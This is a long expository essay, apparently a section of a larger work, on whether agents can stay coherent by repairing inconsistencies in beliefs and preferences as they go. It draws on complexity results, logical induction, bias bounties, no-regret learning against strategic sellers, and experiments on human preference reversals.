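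If a timetable without clashes exists, these beliefs are coherent, because the agent can rotate its days to get three such timetables and give each a probability of one third. If none exists, no possible outcome fits the agent's certainties, and a bookmaker can exploit the agent. Checking the agent's beliefs is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether such a timetable exists, which is NP-complete. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found easier cases, such as claims about pairs of statements whose connections never form a loop.

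This difficulty also gives an incoherent agent some protection. A bookmaker has to know that a set of bets will win in every outcome, and in the same analysis, checking this is another NP-complete problem. A conflict spread over hundreds of beliefs may never lose the agent any money, because nobody can find it. That is a point in favour of reactive repair. But a bookmaker who chooses the questions can build in a conflict from the start, and one who tries only small sets of claims has a much easier search.

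### Checking a few claims at a time

An agent can make that easier search first. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers bettors who can combine bets on at most *k* related claims. For any fixed *k*, an agent can check itself against all such bettors in polynomial time by solving one small linear program for each set of claims. The table shows the number of sets for an agent with 100 claims.

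| Claims in a set | Number of sets | Most combinations of answers in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 5 | About 75 million | 32 |
| 10 | About 17 trillion | 1,024 |

Checking every pair and triple of claims takes little computation, but checking every set of ten takes too much for most purposes. Dragonevskiy reduces the number of sets to check by testing only those that match a known rule of inference, such as a claim and its negation. The agent must also know how the claims in each set are related, which can be hard to determine because it can be NP-hard to tell whether even one complicated statement could be true.

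Each level of checking detects everything the levels below it detect, but misses some larger books. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, the forecast gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next, and an 81.67% chance that it would fall in either. Any two of these figures are consistent, but all three together are not, because the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys the two separate ranges and sells the combined one, with a third of a unit on each, makes a sure profit of about 0.011 units.

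Books that pass checks at much higher levels can still be profitable for the bookmaker. Suppose eleven people sit round a table, each belonging to one of two political parties, and an agent is certain that everyone belongs to a different party from the person on their left. Any ten of these eleven claims can be true together, but all eleven can't, because the parties would have to alternate round the table and eleven is odd. A bookmaker can therefore charge the agent $1 for a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true, collecting $11 and paying back at most $10. Checking every set of ten claims would not reveal the inconsistency.

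### Finding a loop and finding the smallest repair

Loops of preferences are much easier to detect. A program can go from each option to the ones the agent prefers to it, and report a loop if it returns to an option on its current path. This takes time proportional to the number of options plus the number of preferences. For a thousand options with every pair compared, that is roughly half a million steps.

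An agent that acquires preferences one at a time could repeat the whole search after each one, but faster methods keep a ranking of the options that agrees with every preference so far. A new preference that fits the ranking can't create a loop. If it doesn't fit, the program either rearranges part of the ranking or finds a loop. *Incremental Strongly Connected Components with Predictions* (Deng, McCauley and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bounds for methods of this kind. The table applies them to two cases, with *n* options and *m* preferences, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

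| Method | Total steps | 1,000 options, every pair compared | 1 million options, 3 million preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search again after every preference | *m*² | 250 billion | 9 trillion |
| Best ranking method for many comparisons | *n*² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Best ranking method for few comparisons | *m*^(4/3) | 40 million | 430 million |

*Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2023) proved that a program can find the first loop in total time that grows only slightly faster than *m*. Deng and colleagues consider this method impractical because it is faster only on unrealistically large problems. Their own program starts from a prediction of the order in which connections will arrive. If the prediction is fairly accurate, the program is nearly as fast as if it were given the correct order in advance.

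An agent that uses a ranking method checks each preference as it arrives and keeps a consistent ranking until a loop appears. So for simple preferences between listed options, full coherence takes hardly any more computation than careful local checking. These bounds assume that the agent only adds preferences. The total computation may be higher if it also drops old ones to repair loops.

Choosing the best repair is much harder. Finding the smallest set of preferences whose removal breaks every loop is called the minimum feedback arc set problem. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that it is NP-hard even if the agent has compared every pair of options. In that case, though, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the minimum as the designer wants, but getting closer takes more computation.

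Repairing one loop at a time avoids this problem, but it can delete far more than necessary. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y by $2. It also prefers Y to each of a hundred other options by $1, and each of those options to X by $3. This makes a hundred loops, all of which include the preference for X over Y. If each trade costs $1, an agent that deletes the weakest preference in each loop will lose $3 on every loop and delete a hundred preferences worth $100 in total. It could have broken every loop by deleting only its preference for X over Y, which is worth $2.

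A designer who wants full coherence doesn't have to find the smallest repair either. One quick method is to list the options in any order and count the preferences that match that order. If fewer than half match, the designer reverses the list. Dropping the preferences that still don't match removes every loop and at most half of the preferences. The task becomes hard when the designer tries to keep as many preferences as possible, and this is true of both designs.

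Economists have found the same contrast in shopping data. A purchase shows that a customer preferred one bundle of goods to the others they could afford, and a program can check in polynomial time whether a series of purchases fits some utility function. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) studies the smallest number of purchases one would have to ignore to make the rest consistent. A program can find this number in polynomial time when there are two goods, but the problem is NP-complete when there are three. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) reports a similar result for survey answers. Testing whether the answers are consistent is tractable, but measuring how nearly consistent they are is intractable unless P = NP.

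### When a local repair is not cheap

Minimal repairs to logical beliefs can be harder still. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that standard methods of propositional belief revision belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) recounts. Computer scientists believe that problems at this level would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

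The extra difficulty comes from requiring the change to be minimal. After a revision, the agent should believe a claim if it is true in every situation that fits the new information and stays as close as possible to the old beliefs. To show that it should not believe the claim, the agent must find one of these situations where the claim is false. For each candidate, it must search again to check that no other situation that fits the new information is closer. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) gives the same second-level result for a related method of updating beliefs, and reports that the problem drops to the first level when beliefs are restricted to simple rules of the form "if these things are true, so is that".

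An agent that stores its history of revisions may have trouble working out what it currently believes. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) compares several revision methods and finds that this is hard under all of them. Under one method, lexicographic revision, the agent can compare the plausibility of two given situations in polynomial time, but under several others even that comparison is NP-hard or similarly difficult.

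The repair for money pumps described earlier avoids these searches because the agent's ledger already contains the loop and the agent only has to compare a few strengths. The agent doesn't look for the smallest change to all its beliefs and preferences.

Fixing one inconsistency can create another. Suppose the agent with the three stock forecasts lowers its probability for the combined range from 81.67% to 78.33%, so that it equals the sum of the separate ranges. If the agent had also given an 18.33% chance to the return falling outside the combined range, those two probabilities used to add up to 100% and now add up to 96.66%. The repair has removed one Dutch book and created another, so the agent has to keep checking the forecasts related to each one it changes.

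### Does intractability count against coherent agents?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also use computational difficulty to question whether advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that doing so coherently is often intractable, relying on a 2022 result by Modibo Camara. Camara showed that an agent with certain simple utility functions can compute, in polynomial time, choices that satisfy the axioms, but that for a large class of other utility functions it can't. An agent of the second kind could maximise its utility only approximately, or it could satisfy the axioms but might then fall far short of the best result by its original utility function.

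The difficulty arises when choices affect one another's value. An agent that must accept or refuse each of fifty offers can decide on each one separately if the offers' values are independent. If they aren't, there are about a quadrillion combinations, and for some patterns of interaction no known method is much better than searching through them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) likewise argues that even rational agents with perfect information often couldn't compute what classical economic theory expects of them.

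Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would fail if every NP problem turned out to have a fast solution, or if advanced systems had enough computing power to solve the relevant problems anyway. A more immediate limitation is that the argument is a stronger objection to maximising a particular complicated utility function than to coherence, because an agent that satisfies the axioms while giving up its original goals is still coherent.

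The same is true of beliefs. Suppose an agent keeps a list of a thousand detailed scenarios, with weights that add up to 1, and answers every question by adding the weights of the scenarios in which the claim is true. All its answers are coherent, and it never has to search for conflicts. Dragonevskiy concludes from the NP-completeness result that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. That holds for an agent that must check or reconcile beliefs from many sources, but not for one that derives every answer from a single model. Such an agent may still be inaccurate, because a thousand scenarios can leave out the one that happens.

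Reactive repair doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing well, either. An agent with conflicting preferences still has to decide how to respond to the fifty offers. Its advantage is that it can use different rules of thumb in different situations without first making them consistent.

### Is a partial repair worth having?

For beliefs, there is good reason to think that getting closer to coherence is useful even when an agent can't compute full coherence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. It also proves that no alternative to a coherent set is more accurate in every outcome.

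They measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which sets penalties so that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state their real probabilities. The usual example is squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%.

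| Probabilities for rain and dry | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The proof for squared error is geometric. If the two probabilities are the coordinates of a point, the coherent assignments form the straight line from "certainly rain" to "certainly dry". The penalty for each outcome is the squared distance from the point to that outcome's end of the line. Moving a point that is off the line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both ends, so the penalty falls whether or not it rains. Here the repair moves each coordinate by 0.1, so the penalty falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The only coherent assignments that do better than 60/60 in both kinds of weather give rain a probability between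 about 49% and 51%. The coherent assignment of 60/40 does better if it rains but worse if it doesn't.

Dragonevskiy extends this result to local checks. If an agent moves to the nearest set of probabilities that passes the checks at some level, its squared error falls in every possible outcome, even if larger conflicts remain. The same geometry applies when the agent repairs a single conflict. The agent with the three stock forecasts could raise its probability for each separate range by about 1.1 percentage points and lower its probability for the combined range by the same amount. This may create a conflict with a neighbouring belief, but each repair of this kind reduces the agent's error, so an agent that always repairs its beliefs this way can never return to an earlier set of beliefs. An agent that reverses its preferences can return to ones it held before. There is no matching theorem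 for preferences, because a preference between A and B has no true answer to get closer to.

An agent can benefit from a repair without completing it. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that if an agent moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent assignment, every step can both improve its accuracy, whatever the truth turns out to be, and reduce its exposure to Dutch books, given suitable measures of each. Moving from 60/60 to 55/55, halfway to the coherent 50/50, lowers the squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 and the arbitrage profit from 0.1 to 0.05.

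Other ways of becoming less incoherent don't guarantee this. An agent that gives rain 95% and dry weather 10% is closer to coherence than one that gives each 60%, since its probabilities add up to 105% instead of 120%. But if the day is dry, its squared error is 1.71, compared with 0.52 for the other agent.

Even a repair with guaranteed benefits may be the wrong one. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but gives a probability of 20% to heads and also to tails. The nearest coherent assignment is 50/50, which would lower his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin landed. Now suppose he must choose between two bets:

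| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Joshua chooses G, the better bet, if he uses his original 20% for heads, but he chooses F after the repair. He would do better to keep 20% for heads and raise tails to 80%. This isn't certain to improve his accuracy, because his squared error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but his expected error at the true chances is only 0.32. Konek objects persuasively that protection from Dutch books doesn't measure how well beliefs guide action. The nearest coherent assignment is a sensible default for an agent that knows nothing more, but an agent with relevant evidence should use that evidence to choose the repair.

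New evidence can also undo the benefit of a partial repair. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more incoherent, depending on what it happens to learn. Suppose an agent gives these probabilities to a storm alarm and tomorrow's weather:

| | Rain | Dry | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Alarm stays silent | 45% | 45% | 90% |

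The only mistake is in the top row, where the figures add up to 12% instead of 10%, and it allows an arbitrage profit of less than 0.01. If the alarm stays silent, the agent divides 45% by 90% and gets a coherent 50% each for rain and dry weather. If it sounds, the agent divides 6% by 10% and gets 60% for each, which raises the arbitrage profit to 0.1.

De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the standard updating rule isn't defined for incoherent beliefs, and they extend the Dutch book argument for that rule to cover them. An agent without a safe way to update can't assume that a conflict it left alone for being small will stay small, so it needs to check the conflict again whenever it learns something relevant.

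## What protection does an agent have if it learns only from its losses?

An agent that learns from its losses can stop an opponent from exploiting it forever, and in some settings the number of repairs it will need has a known limit. But these guarantees concern long-run totals and averages. They allow large losses early on, depend on how the agent learns, and don't cover losses the agent can't recover from.

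The earlier limit on losses applies to a fixed list of options and preferences that don't change. The results below are about agents that face new questions every day or opponents who adapt to them.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit forever

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies beliefs about mathematics, where no real reasoner can be fully coherent. Someone can know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of pi and still have no idea whether it is a 7. Coherence would require certainty about the digit, as it did for the truth of logic mentioned earlier, so anyone who has done the calculation can make a sure profit from anyone who hasn't.

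The solution treats probabilities as market prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each ticket and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile a slower process, such as a program that searches for proofs, outputs more and more theorems.

A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* is polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that doesn't contradict the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed number but rise without limit.

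Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked only $5, and it then makes 50 cents a day, so its profit can grow without limit. A reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profit from it while risking only a limited amount. The criterion is weaker than de Finetti's ban on Dutch books because it excludes traders that would need too much computation and allows any finite loss.

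Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program works like this:

1. It lists all the efficient traders, and on day *n* it considers the first *n* of them.
2. It runs a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and shrinks or cancels any trade that could take a copy's losses past its budget.
3. It merges all the copies into one combined trader, in which trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*).
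4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices exist because the traders must respond to prices without sudden jumps. If we raise the price of every ticket the combined trader would buy and lower the price of every ticket it would sell, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The program tries one set of prices after another until it gets close enough.

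Without the rule against sudden jumps in a trader's orders, the search could fail. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought the ticket below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every price. If its orders have to change smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither.

The combined trader can gain at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second, $1/8 on the third and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. If one trader could gain without limit, so could the combined trader, because that trader has a fixed share in it and the budgets keep everyone else's weighted losses to $2 at most. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices. But the resulting limit on a single trader's winnings is very loose. It is 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars, where *k* is the trader's position on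 the list and *b* is its budget in dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $10, that is more than $3 billion.

This program works out what its opponents will do before it sets its prices, so it isn't reactive in the ordinary sense. It is closer to the design that checks each trade in advance. The criterion doesn't require this kind of prediction, and its consequences apply to any reasoner that meets it, whatever method the reasoner uses.

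The main consequence is that the reasoner's probabilities become coherent in the limit. Each price must settle. If a ticket's price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The settled prices must also obey the axioms of probability. If they broke the addition rule, a trader could profit every day from the same three bets as the bookmaker in the tournament example. The reasoner never has to check its beliefs for coherence, because resisting the traders is enough.

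It also learns some things long before anyone proves them. If a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

No program can name, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, a deadline after which the reasoner's price for that sentence stays above that level. If a program could do this, you could find out whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price was still too low after a deadline had passed. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles at a value below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory rich enough to describe computer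 programs.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time of their program unspecified and describe it as "ultimately impractical". The program also deals only with beliefs, so it doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences. Their result is strong evidence that an agent can become coherent just by resisting exploitation, but a designer can't use it to predict how much the agent will lose before it becomes coherent.

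### Counting the repairs

A designer can get a definite limit if every repair has to improve the same measurable quantity by some minimum amount. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, use this idea to repair predictive models. Their scheme resembles the bug bounties software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Outsiders look for a group of cases on which the model does badly. To claim a reward, they must submit a rule that picks out the group and a second model that does better on it. The second model is needed because some groups are hard for any model to predict.

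The repair uses the new model for cases in the group and the old one for all others. If the group makes up 10% of cases and the new model cuts the error rate there from 50% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points.

The counting argument has three steps:

1. The organiser accepts a correction only if it lowers the overall error by at least some amount *ε*.
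2. If the error starts at *L*, then after *T* corrections it is at most *L* − *Tε*.
3. The error can't be negative, so *T* is at most *L*/*ε*.

If a model has a 30% error rate and each repair must lower that rate by at least one percentage point, the model will need at most 30 repairs, however many people examine it. At $1,000 per percentage point, the organiser would pay at most $30,000 in total.

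An agent that breaks loops by reversing its preferences has no such limit, because one reversal can undo another. Even in the bounty scheme, a new repair could make the model worse on an overlapping group where an earlier repair had improved it. Globus-Harris and colleagues show how to prevent this, apart from small statistical errors.

In practice, the organiser has to estimate each improvement from a sample, and people who submit enough attempts will eventually find one that looks good by luck. The scheme guards against this by testing submissions on hidden data and revealing only whether they pass. For a million submissions, a threshold of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula requires about 1.1 billion test cases, though the paper mentions methods that would cut this by a factor of about ten. The guaranteed improvement per repair also drops to half a percentage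 point, so the limit in the example rises to 60 repairs.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't correct errors caused by gathering the wrong data. If a group is missing from the data, nobody can show that the model does badly on that group. When submissions stop, the model may be as good as possible, or people may have failed to find what is wrong with it.

A bounty limits the number of repairs, but it doesn't limit the harm a flaw does before someone reports it. This matters more for an agent that trades, because someone who discovers a money pump has little reason to report it if exploiting it pays more than the bounty.

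### How a seller drains a buyer that learns

Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner does against an unpredictable opponent. It is how much worse the learner did than the best fixed rule in some comparison class. In the simplest case, the rules are "always choose option A", "always choose option B" and so on. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard methods. In one of them, exponential weights, the learner chooses at random but is more likely to pick options that have had high payoffs so far. With *k* options, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its average regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*). For ten options and payoffs of up to $1, that is about 3 cents a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.3 cents over a million.

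This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of payoffs, but a reactive agent that has it can still be exploited. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that a seller can capture almost all the gains from trade with a buyer who learns in this way.

In their example, a seller offers a buyer one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer half of the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $1.

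| Value to the buyer | Rounds 1–600 (free) | Rounds 601–800 ($1) | Rounds 801–1,200 ($1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| 50 cents | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| $1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

For each value, the buyer keeps a running total of what it has gained by accepting, and it keeps accepting while the total is above zero. When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents in a free round and loses 75 cents in a paid one, so the total runs out around round 800. When the item is worth 50 cents, each paid round cancels the gain from one free round, and the total lasts until the end.

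The seller collects $200 in rounds 601 to 800 and another $200 after that, when the buyer accepts half of the offers. The best fixed price would have brought in only $300. By offering the buyer more possible bids and timing the changes carefully, the seller can collect nearly all of the $600 the items are worth to the buyer.

The buyer finishes $150 ahead and has zero regret, since it would have done no better by always accepting or always refusing at any of the three values. This is therefore not quite a money pump. But the buyer would have finished $300 ahead if it had refused every price above what the item was worth. Braverman and colleagues point out that its mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the pattern. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly.

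The trick works on any "mean-based" learner, meaning one that rarely picks an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best option's. Many standard methods are mean-based, including exponential weights. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several such buyers.

Braverman and colleagues also found a remedy. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 25 cents and stop buying after round 800. A learner can detect this if it also compares its results with what it would have earned by behaving as it does at lower values. In the long run, the seller can earn hardly more from such a learner than by charging the best fixed price.

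### Why low swap regret limits the opponent's gain

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved a more general version using a stricter measure called swap regret. It considers each option separately and asks how much the learner would have gained by choosing something else every time it chose that option. They illustrate the difference with a game like this one, in which the first figure in each cell is the learner's payoff and the second is the opponent's:

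| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 cent, 0 | −$1, −$2 | 0, −$2 |
| Down | −$1, 0 | $1, −$2 | 0, $2 |

If the opponent announced fixed odds of playing Up or Down and the learner made its best reply, the opponent could expect to gain nothing. But suppose the opponent plays Up for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Down for the rest. A learner that always picks the option with the best total so far will play Left and earn $5. When the opponent switches to Down, Left loses $1 a round, so after five rounds the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn it $1 a round, but Middle's total is about −$500 and won't return to zero until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 495 rounds, and the opponent collects $990.

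The learner ends with nothing, and no single option would have done better over the whole game, so it has no ordinary regret. Its swap regret is $495, because Middle would have earned $1 in each round where the learner played Right.

A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each option it plays. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle is ahead after one round. The learner soon moves to Middle, and the opponent then loses $2 a round.

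We can prove that this always works by grouping the rounds according to what the learner chose. Low swap regret means that the learner's choice in each group was close to the best reply to the opponent's mix of moves in that group. So the opponent did not do much better in any group than if it had announced that mix beforehand. Its average gain over the whole game therefore can't stay above what it could get by announcing its strategy in advance.

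Computer scientists can convert any low-regret method into one with low swap regret, so this protection is available in practice. With only two options, ordinary low regret is enough. That covers an agent that keeps deciding whether to accept the same trade, but not the buyer above, whose value for the item kept changing. Low swap regret is also necessary, since *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that an opponent can gain more in some game against any learner without it. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends both the sufficiency and necessity results to a richer class of games and gives an efficient learning method for them.

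The limit may take a long time to have any effect. Hartline describes a game in which an opponent who should gain nothing can still make 50 cents a round while the learner's average regret is only half a cent.

Two results from November 2026 identify further gaps. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) considers learners with a limited budget, for whom low regret against every sequence is impossible. Suppose an agent can afford 500 purchases. It can make 50 cents on each of the first 500 offers, and after that there will be either 500 offers that make $1 each or no good offers. The agent misses out on $250 if it spends its whole budget early and the better offers come, or if it saves everything and they don't. If it spends half, it falls $125 short of the best rule in either case. These shortfalls grow in proportion to the length of the game.

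An agent that learns only from its losses can still resist manipulation. Fikioris and colleagues give an efficient method that never exceeds its budget and stops an opponent from gaining much more than the opponent could by announcing its plan in advance. The method also has low regret during any long stretch in which the opponent's odds stay the same. With a budget, resisting manipulation no longer ensures low regret, so the learner has to secure each protection separately.

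*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent can manipulate a group of learners even if each has low swap regret. The paper gives methods that protect the whole group, but they require the learners to compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that are best replies to each other) in every round. It also proves that no fast method exists for games in general unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. This is a problem for an agent built as a committee of parts that learn separately, but if the parts can share private random numbers, it reduces to the easier case of a single learner.

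### What a reactive agent needs, and the loss that no guarantee covers

These theorems protect a reactive agent only if its losses meet four conditions.

| Losses must be | Why | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The limit on regret is proportional to the largest possible payoff | The limit can exceed everything the agent owns |
| Repeated | The agent needs many similar rounds to learn from | The guarantee has no time to take effect |
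| Noticed | The agent must see its payoffs, or someone must report the flaw | The flaw stays in place |
| Recoverable | The agent must be able to go on playing | Later lessons come too late |

The first condition is stricter than it looks. If an agent chooses between two options for 10,000 rounds, with up to $1 million at stake in each round, the upper bound on its total regret under exponential weights is about $167 million, which doesn't protect an agent that has only $1 million.

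None of these guarantees covers a single irreversible loss. The standard theory of regret assumes, as Hartline explains, that an action affects only the payoff in the current round. Bankruptcy violates this assumption because it also removes every later opportunity. Measured regret also excludes most of the damage, because once the agent is bankrupt, all its options pay nothing, so it can't do worse than the best of them and its regret stops growing.

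The other two results have the same gap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets their criterion still meets it after any change to its prices on a finite number of days, so one day of ruinous prices doesn't count as exploitation. Their construction gives the traders budgets but assumes that the reasoner can always pay. In the bias bounty scheme, no single error can count for more than 1, so a fatal mistake counts as no worse than any other complete failure.

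A better learning method can't close this gap. Suppose an agent has a button that either pays $10 every time or empties its account for good. It has no evidence about which, and no earlier loss could have provided any. If the button pays, an agent that never presses it adds $10 to its regret every round. To keep its regret low, the agent must eventually press the button, and doing so will ruin the agent if the button is the kind that empties the account.

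The protection has to come from a limit set before the loss. An agent with $1,000 that never risks more than $10 on one deal can survive 99 bad deals and learn from each. The earlier bound on losses from preference loops, $450 for ten options and $1 trades, protects an agent with $1,000, but an agent with $300 might go bankrupt before it finished its repairs. A spending limit doesn't help when the agent could lose something other than money, such as the only copy of a file, so the designer has to tell the agent in advance which actions it can't undo.

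## Do people correct inconsistent preferences when these are pointed out or cost them money?

People often correct an inconsistency after losing money to it, and tend to correct simple slips once someone shows them the conflict. They are much less willing to change conflicting preferences that they have a reason for. Their behaviour is a useful test of reactive repair, because people constantly have conflicting preferences and fix some of them as they go.

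Someone who stops losing money hasn't necessarily repaired anything. Three different changes can end the losses, and the way to tell them apart is to see what the person does when no trader is around:

| What changed | What the person does afterwards, with no trader present |
|---|---|
| They repaired the preference | Their choices and stated values agree |
| They learned to refuse the trade | The old conflict is still there |
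| They copied the market price | Their stated values follow the last price they saw |

### How common are cyclic preferences?

Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on cycles in 1969. His five gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. At each step the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance rose by one in 24. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Most of his eight subjects tended to pick the higher prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared the two ends, which makes a cycle. The academic with three contracts reasoned in the same way about rank and pay. However, Tversky had picked these eight from 18 people because a first test suggested that they would behave like this, so his experiment can show that cycles occur, but not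 how often.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky asked about each pair of gambles 20 times and looked at which one each person usually chose. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They object to relying on usual choices, arguing that someone can usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A without ever having a cyclic preference.

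Suppose a person switches between three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, and holds each equally often. Each ranking is transitive. But two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the person's usual choices form a cycle.

This explanation is testable because it limits how often a person can make each choice. In any single ranking, at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true. If a person's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the frequencies of the three choices can therefore add up to at most 200%. A mixture could produce frequencies of two-thirds each, but not 80% each, which would add up to 240%. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies fit a mixture of transitive rankings, which leaves much less firm evidence of cycles than the older literature suggests.

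A person with shifting rankings can still lose money. Suppose they pay $1 for a swap whenever they prefer the new option at that moment. They will accept each offer in the three-option cycle two times out of three, so a trader needs 4.5 offers on average to take them round the cycle and collect $3. Reactive repair has trouble here because there is no lasting preference to delete. Thinking harder may not help either, because if the person checked their ranking many times before each trade and followed the majority, they would turn the shifting rankings into a lasting cycle.

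### One pair of bets

Preference reversals are much easier to produce. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each one. One bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. People often chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 subjects priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

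One male college student faced these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 | 1,600 points | 25/36 | 150 points | 385 points |
| Bet B | 35/36 | 400 points | 1/36 | 100 points | 386 points |

The bets are worth almost the same on average. The student chose B all three times, but bid 500, 650 and then 550 points for A and only 400 for B. In a recorded interview, Lichtenstein asked him to explain this and then took him through a money pump. He agreed to pay 550 points for A, to swap A for B, and to sell B back for 401 points. That left him with no bet and 149 fewer points.

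When Lichtenstein first pointed out the mismatch, the participant said he had no qualms about it. After the trades, he agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something, but would need more time to think. He could have become consistent by cutting his price for A to 399 points or less, but he said he would do that only to look rational, because he wouldn't really part with A for so little. He could also have switched his choice to A, but he couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing A than B. He had changed neither his price nor his choice when the interview ended.

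Someone may notice a conflict in their preferences and know what would remove it, yet still not correct it. The student saw two possible repairs and disliked both. A program that deletes its weakest preference would not have this problem, but it would need a measure of strength that applied to both choices and prices, and the student's choices conflicted with his prices.

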